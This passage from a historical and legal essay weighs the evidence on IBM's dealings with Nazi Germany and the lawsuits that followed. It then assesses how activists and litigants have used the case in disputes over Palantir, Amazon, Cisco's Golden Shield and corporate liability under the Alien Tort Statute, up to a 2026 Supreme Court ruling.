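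On 3 December 1941 Chauncey, IBM's lawyer, visited the State Department. According to the official memo, he was afraid "that his company may some day be blamed for cooperating with the Germans". Black finds this telling. It does show that Chauncey saw the business might look bad, but we can't tell from it what cooperation he had in mind. IBM's treasurer had written to the Secretary of State about the Dehomag shares the day before, so Chauncey had probably come about the ownership dispute.

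### After 1941: Geneva and the custodian

Two months before Pearl Harbor, Watson told all IBM's subsidiaries to make their own decisions and not ask headquarters for advice or help until further notice. He wrote that headquarters could not take part in their affairs "as we did in normal times" because of world conditions.

Read literally, the instruction ended New York's control. Black reads it as cover and says "it was business as usual throughout the war". Friedländer thought the answer to whether New York kept control depended partly on how one interprets the instruction and partly on Black's sources. Even the literal reading reflects badly on IBM, because Watson was admitting that New York had taken part until then, and he told his managers to decide for themselves when he could have told them to stop supplying Germany.

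When America and Germany went to war, Germany put Dehomag under an enemy property custodian, an official appointed to run companies owned by enemy nationals. The custodian took over the management, but IBM remained the owner and the profits stayed in blocked accounts. Cesarani finds it ironic that the war saved Dehomag for IBM by putting it in the hands of someone who protected IBM's interests. After 1945 IBM set about recovering the company and its machines. It is unclear how much IBM earned from the war. The complaint values Dehomag at 56.6 million Reichsmarks at the end of 1946, while American Heritage says the firm made toys out of scrap metal in the summer of 1945 to pay its staff.

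Black's case for the war years therefore depends on IBM's office in neutral Geneva. He says deals there were "fundamentally untraceable" because they could pass through a maze of banks. Friedländer noted that this central argument rested on two New York Times articles from 1945 and 1946, and questioned whether they were enough.

Information about IBM's European business reached New York during the war, though none of the documents described here is an order from New York to Dehomag, the German subsidiary. In 1942 IBM's Geneva office sent New York a report on the subsidiaries' activities in Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey, all neutral countries. It sent another in August 1943 on French and German business in Switzerland. New York also received quarterly reports from occupied France as late as 1942, including one on the leasing of machines to Germany. At least one subsidiary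 traded with an Axis country, as IBM's Swedish company was selling machines from Italy. An American diplomat in Stockholm, who called the business "transactions with the enemy", reported in September 1942 that the Swedish company could not get out of the deal because a contract barred its Italian counterpart from selling to anyone else.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Black showed ITBusiness.ca a July 1942 contract with the Reich that had IBM New York's name in large type on the first page (*IBM's darkest chapter*). The complaint describes a similar contract from August 1942, for a sorting machine, made through the Amsterdam subsidiary. IBM leased out its machines, so a contract would naturally name the owner, even if no one in New York saw it. The complaint also says Chauncey met the manager of IBM's Prague subsidiary in Berlin in 1942 and authorised him to buy machines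 from Dehomag. Chauncey, an American company lawyer, could hardly have visited Berlin that year. The manager, whose account dates from July 1945, probably misdated one of Chauncey's earlier trips.

Carter, the Justice Department investigator, wrote that IBM was "in a class with the Nazis". Black quotes this with approval, but it was Carter's opinion, and his investigation produced no results. Carter thought the decisive records must be in Geneva. Friedman suggests that IBM's connections in Washington protected it, and Friedländer also wondered whether someone senior had helped. IBM sent its managers in neutral countries memos telling them to repossess machines and stop trading with subsidiaries in enemy territory. Black says the company wrote these to create a false paper trail. Neal found that Black supports this claim by citing an internal memo that he never quotes.

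### Knowledge of murder, and the power to stop supply

Nobody has shown that IBM's New York headquarters knew its machines were helping to murder people. The most direct evidence in the complaint is two machine inventories, from September 1940 and June 1941, that allegedly listed equipment in concentration camps. This reading relies on the word *Lager*, which can mean a camp but in a company's list of machines much more often means a warehouse or stock. Here it almost certainly means "warehouse", because Luebke and Milton, whom the complaint itself quotes, date the Hollerith offices in the camps to after mid-1944.

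Black also argues that IBM engineers must have designed the codes for the camps, including one for "special treatment", the Nazi euphemism for killing. If so, those engineers knew about the killing, but they were working in Europe under German control, and their knowledge is not evidence of what Watson knew.

Watson would have learned about the genocide in general by 17 December 1942 at the latest, when the State Department confirmed that the Nazis were exterminating the Jews of Europe. By then he could do little about the machines already in Germany, because a custodian ran the German subsidiary and German plants were producing 90 to 95 per cent of the cards the country used. He could still have pressed his managers in neutral countries harder, though it is unknown how much equipment reached Germany through them.

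Watson's conduct in the earlier years is much harder to defend. Until 1941 IBM's New York headquarters could have refused to send Dehomag capital, machines and parts. Refusing would not have stopped the persecution, and after the mid-1930s it might only have slowed the supply of machines, but Watson had the power to refuse and knew what kind of government he was supplying. The evidence supports a charge that IBM knowingly did business with a persecuting state and helped it to classify its population, but not that IBM's headquarters knowingly took part in the murder of the Jews.

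### The lawsuits

The survivors' lawyers filed their complaint in a federal court in Brooklyn in February 2001, days before Black's book came out. They sued only the American parent company, for its conduct in the United States, and asked the court to make IBM open its archives and give up its profits. They relied on the Alien Tort Claims Act, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law.

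Anthony Sebok, a law professor who analysed the suit for FindLaw that March, expected it to fail. He wrote that it would be very hard to prove that IBM had intended to help with the crimes before 1940, and even harder to prove that it had much control over Dehomag afterwards. Profiting from a murderous state was not illegal under the Act. The claim was also decades late, and he was not satisfied by the lawyers' answer that IBM had concealed the evidence. He thought the lesson of the case was moral. IBM had developed "a certain sort of blindness" in its obsession with keeping a monopoly, and he doubted that any law could forbid such blindness.

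The suit ended without a judge deciding it. Germany complained that it was holding up payments from a new compensation fund for former slave and forced labourers. JTA reported in March that the lawyers were withdrawing the suit, and they dropped it in April. IBM's German division had paid $3 million into the fund without admitting liability.

A Roma organisation, Gypsy International Recognition and Compensation Action, then sued in Geneva, where IBM had its European headquarters during the war. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM lawsuit (Holocaust claim by Gypsies)* (2002), the organisation represented five people orphaned by the Holocaust and asked for $20,000 for each. IBM replied that the Nazis had taken over its German subsidiary and that it could not be responsible for how they used the machines.

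The first court said it had no jurisdiction, but an appeal court overruled it in June 2004. JTA's *New details about IBM aid to Nazis in WWII* quotes the appeal judge, who noted that Dehomag's own publications had praised the machines' speed and reliability in censuses and "racial biology". The judge wrote that it did not "seem unreasonable to deduce" that IBM's technical assistance had made the Nazis' crimes easier to commit. The judge gave this as a reason to let the case go ahead, before the court had heard the evidence. In April 2005 the lower court dismissed the claim because too much time had passed, and Switzerland's supreme court upheld the decision in 2006. Neither the American nor the Swiss courts ruled on whether IBM was complicit.

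## How people writing about AI use the case, and how well the comparison holds

Many technology workers and some civil liberties lawyers treat IBM's complicity in the Nazis' crimes as settled. For more than a decade they have cited IBM in arguments about government databases, facial recognition and internet surveillance. Some conclude from the case that engineers should refuse certain work, while others conclude that companies should drop certain customers or collect less data.

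### A pledge not to build a register

During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump floated a government register of Muslims. That December Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, and several co-organisers published the "Never Again" pledge for technology workers. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, reports that the pledge had about 60 signatures on the first day and nearly 3,000 when it closed. According to MeriTalk, the signatories included employees of Google, Twitter, Uber and IBM itself.

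In a pledge described in ANCA's *Tech Leaders Cite Armenian Genocide in Pledge Rejecting Registries* (2016), tech leaders refused to build "a database of people based on their Constitutionally-protected religious beliefs" or to help with mass deportations. They also promised to press their employers to collect and keep less data, to fight unethical or illegal uses of it, and to resign rather than comply. They cited IBM as one precedent, saying it had helped to "digitize and streamline the Holocaust" and so contributed to the deaths of six million Jews.

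The evidence doesn't support that sentence, because the police worked mainly from paper registers and the SS began its punch card file of prisoners only in 1944.

The history better supports the least dramatic of the promises, to collect and keep less data. Officials had promised to use the German ancestry cards of 1939 only for statistics, but the cards ended up in police registration offices. An engineer's refusal to work on the sorting machines would not have prevented this, because the cards already named people and the statisticians had kept them.

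A worker who refuses to build a tool also risks losing their job, and the employer can often find someone else to build it. NeverAgain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* warned signatories of this risk and called the pledge "only a first step" towards organising technology workers.

At about the same time, IBM employees started a petition after their chief executive, Ginni Rometty, wrote to Trump offering to cooperate on jobs. Motherboard reported that they claimed a right to refuse government contracts that violated civil liberties, and it reminded readers of Black's book. When Darrow (2016) reported on the petition in Fortune, 100 of IBM's roughly 378,000 employees had signed it, and IBM had no comment.

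### Amazon, Palantir and the immigration police

In June 2018 some 500 Amazon employees asked the company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling facial recognition to police forces and to stop renting computing infrastructure to Palantir, a data analytics company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, and the employees did not want to help it do so.

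In their letter, which Privacy SOS reproduces, they called on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement and to stop serving Palantir and any other partner that enabled ICE. They wrote that IBM's systems had helped Hitler in the 1940s, that IBM "did not take responsibility then", and that "by the time their role was understood, it was too late".

This is more careful than the pledge, since it makes no claim about how many people the machines helped to kill. But the employees picked the wrong decade, because IBM's power to refuse was greatest in the early 1930s, when Dehomag still depended on cards and money from America, and was almost gone by 1942. If a supplier waits to refuse until everyone understands the customer's crimes, the customer may no longer need what it supplies.

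Amazon and Palantir also do different things for ICE. According to the ACLU, Palantir has run ICE's investigative case system since 2014, under a contract that describes the software as "configured specifically for ICE's operational needs". 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reports that in spring 2025 the company was working on a six-month project to help find people the government had marked for deportation. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the Quaker organisation AFSC, counts $435 million in ICE contracts awarded to the company between 2011 and June 2026. Palantir's work for ICE is fairly close to how Dehomag worked, with engineers fitting a machine to one customer's task and then staying on to service it.

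Amazon rents the same servers to retailers and hospitals, so it is much less involved in what ICE does with them than IBM was in its customers' work. But Amazon may have more power than IBM had to stop that work, because it runs the computers itself and could cut off a customer far more quickly. IBM's leased machines stood in the customers' own offices and would have kept working for a while without IBM. Still, a customer as large as Palantir could probably move from Amazon to another provider.

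In 2019, BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech* reported Amazon's answer, which was that the government should make the rules. IBM could have said the same, since Watson's trade with Germany in the 1930s was legal. If the law is the only limit, he did nothing wrong in those years. The answer is also a little circular when the customer is part of the government that would write the rules.

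Still, it is a better answer for Amazon than it would have been for IBM. Amazon was selling to the elected government of its own country, and people who object to ICE can go to court, lobby Congress or vote. German Jews after 1933 had none of these remedies. People whom ICE deports have some, though fewer than citizens do.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum rejected all analogies between the Holocaust and other events in June 2019, during an argument over whether to call migrant detention centres concentration camps. Hundreds of scholars asked it to withdraw the statement because they thought this position would make learning from the past almost impossible.

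The scholars were right that a ban on comparison is too broad, but the museum had reason to worry. Someone who opens with six million dead invites the reply that ICE is not murdering anyone, and the contract never gets discussed. A writer can compare how Dehomag and Palantir serve their customers without comparing what the customers do. The Amazon letter comes closer to this than the pledge does, although it too names Hitler.

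### From IBM to Cisco

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group, makes the most detailed use of the case. Its brief supported Black South Africans who were suing IBM for supplying the apartheid government, and argued that IBM had done the same for the Nazis. It called the punch card systems the predecessors of the South African systems, and the South African systems the predecessors of the surveillance systems that American companies were then selling to China. Its main example from China was Cisco, which makes networking equipment.

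The foundation wanted companies to be liable when they build customised tools, and provide continuing support for them, with the clear purpose of helping a government violate human rights, but not merely because a customer misuses "general-purpose technologies".

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out their allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). No court has tested the allegations at trial, and Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

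According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong online, but Chinese engineers did not know how to build it. Cisco won the work in 2001. Its engineers in the United States designed a system that analysed patterns of internet activity to identify believers and stored their addresses, browsing histories, finances and family ties. The police allegedly used this information to arrest believers and then, while torturing them, to threaten their relatives.

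If the Golden Shield worked this way, it produced names, which the Hollerith machines of 1933 could not do. In this respect, the comparison with IBM understates the danger of modern tools.

The evidence of tailoring would also be stronger against Cisco. The religion column on Dehomag's census card is weak evidence of intent, because a democratic government had asked the same question in 1925. The plaintiffs say that Cisco handed out brochures at Chinese trade fairs describing its products as useful for *douzheng*, the party's term for its violent campaigns, against Falun Gong, and that Cisco's internal files called believers "viruses". Nothing comparable has turned up in IBM's papers from New York.

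Like Dehomag, Cisco stayed involved after the first sale. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly supported and expanded the Golden Shield for years and later added video surveillance with facial recognition, which became a main way to identify believers at protests.

A supplier that serves a customer for a long time learns a good deal about it. The foundation, citing Black, describes a 13-page inventory that reached New York in 1940 and listed the client, location, type, serial number and value of each machine the German government was using. Watson's lawyer in Berlin boasted that studying customers before each lease gave the company better insight into German business than anyone else had. This knowledge had limits, because an inventory of machines does not show whom their users are looking for. But engineers who maintain a system for recognising Falun Gong's internet traffic must know what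 it is for, even if they never learn whom the police arrest.

If Chinese engineers could not build the system in 2001, a refusal by Cisco would also have had the most effect at the start. Later, Cisco could have stopped upgrades and support, but the equipment already in China would have kept running. Another foreign company might have taken the contract, since the party had invited several American firms to submit proposals.

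The foundation's history is less reliable than its account of how suppliers work. It took nearly all of the history from Black, whose research it called "exhaustive and authoritative", and didn't mention the historians who disagreed with him. It told the court that the number tattooed on Auschwitz prisoners was a punch card number, but Auschwitz began tattooing prisoners in 1941, about three years before the SS started its central card file. The foundation also wrote that the 1939 census looked for people who were one-sixteenth Jewish, which would have required asking about great-great-grandparents.

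These mistakes do little to weaken the comparison with Cisco, which depends on leasing, customisation and service, all well documented. They matter more for the foundation's claim that IBM's headquarters meant to help the Nazis persecute people, because they make it look as if IBM designed the machines for persecution.

### Knowledge or purpose

The South Africans' case against IBM depended on what a company must know or intend to be liable for aiding and abetting a crime. The company must give the criminal practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime, but courts disagree about the required state of mind. Suppose a company sells a government an identity card system, knowing that officials will use it to strip people of their citizenship, but cares only about the fee. The company is liable under a knowledge test but not under a purpose test, because it did not act in order to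 bring the crime about.

The suit had begun in 2002 against dozens of companies under the Alien Tort Statute, also known as the Alien Tort Claims Act, which Holocaust survivors had used against IBM in 2001. By 2015 only Ford and IBM were left as defendants, and the federal appeals court in New York ruled for both in an opinion by Judge José Cabranes (Cabranes (2015), in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co*).

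The plaintiffs made three main claims about IBM. They said it had trained South African officials to produce identity documents, but its South African subsidiary had done that, outside the reach of the statute. They said it had bid for a contract for the passbooks that black South Africans had to carry, but another company, ICL, had won it. Their third and stronger claim was that IBM had developed, in the United States, the hardware and software for the identity cards of Bophuthatswana, one of the territories the government set aside for black ethnic groups. Such cards were an essential part of racial separation, and the court accepted that the statute could cover designing the system in America.

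The claim failed because the court required the plaintiffs to show that IBM acted with "purpose rather than knowledge alone". Cabranes wrote that they had, at most, plausibly alleged that IBM knew its work might help apartheid. He added that they could not plausibly allege that a company developing technology "to collect innocuous population data" had meant to take away black South Africans' nationality.

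The Electronic Frontier Foundation called this outrageous. The plaintiffs had alleged that race was a primary category in the system and that IBM had worked closely with the government to customise it. Evidence of what IBM's managers intended would be in the company's files, which the plaintiffs could not demand until the court let the case proceed. The foundation was right on this point. The German census of 1933 also collected population data that would look innocuous in another country, and whether the data was harmless depended on who collected it.

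David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, challenged the purpose test in his own brief in the case. Scheffer (2015) argued that the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court does not require specific intent for aiding and abetting, and that international tribunals had reaffirmed a knowledge test. The plaintiffs took the case to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it.

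A purpose test would probably have cleared IBM of aiding the Nazis even on Black's account, since he says the company acted for money and not out of antisemitism. The foundation tried to meet the test by inferring purpose from customisation, arguing that a company which designs every card with its customer must share the customer's aims. But a company can understand an aim without sharing it, so customisation proves knowledge rather than purpose. Under a knowledge test, Watson would have had a case to answer over the persecution of the 1930s, though the plaintiffs would still have had to show that the machines had a substantial effect on it.

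### The Supreme Court's ruling of 2026

For a while the Falun Gong plaintiffs did better than the South Africans. A federal court in California dismissed their suit against Cisco in 2014, but the appeals court for the western states revived it in 2023, holding that companies could be liable for aiding and abetting and that knowledge was enough. Cisco appealed to the Supreme Court with the US government's support. It argued that American judges should not allow such suits, because they endanger foreign policy and Congress had not authorised them, but it did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting.

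The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026. By six votes to three, it held that judges may no longer create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute. The statute sets out which courts may hear certain cases but does not give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise such rights for serious violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, said this power was "nonexistent". She left open only claims like those familiar in 1789, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

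One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held, eight to one, that this law applies to people who subject someone to torture, but not to people who help them do it.

The justices did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, or whether the right test is knowledge or purpose. The choice of test no longer matters under the Alien Tort Statute, because there is no claim left to apply it to. If Holocaust survivors filed their 2001 suit against IBM today, a judge would have to dismiss it, even with conclusive evidence against Watson.

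Few plaintiffs had won under the statute anyway. Sotomayor cites a study that found 52 of 300 suits up to 2022 had succeeded. But Barrett noted that many others had ended in large settlements, so the risk of being sued still cost companies money. Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, points out that technology companies were more exposed than most because their engineers can support a foreign police force from a desk in California.

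Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, writes that American companies are now free to help repressive governments. This goes somewhat too far, since he also says that victims can still sue in state courts and abroad. He quotes Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, who fears that companies will feel equally safe helping their own government build mass surveillance or weapons that commit war crimes autonomously.

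Those routes are open but difficult. Victims can bring ordinary injury claims under state law, or ask an American court to apply the law of the country where the harm happened. In 2024 a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita responsible under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. If victims sue abroad, the foreign court may have no jurisdiction over an American company, and the evidence is usually in the United States. Congress could pass a law allowing suits like the one against Cisco, but Batt sees no sign that it will.
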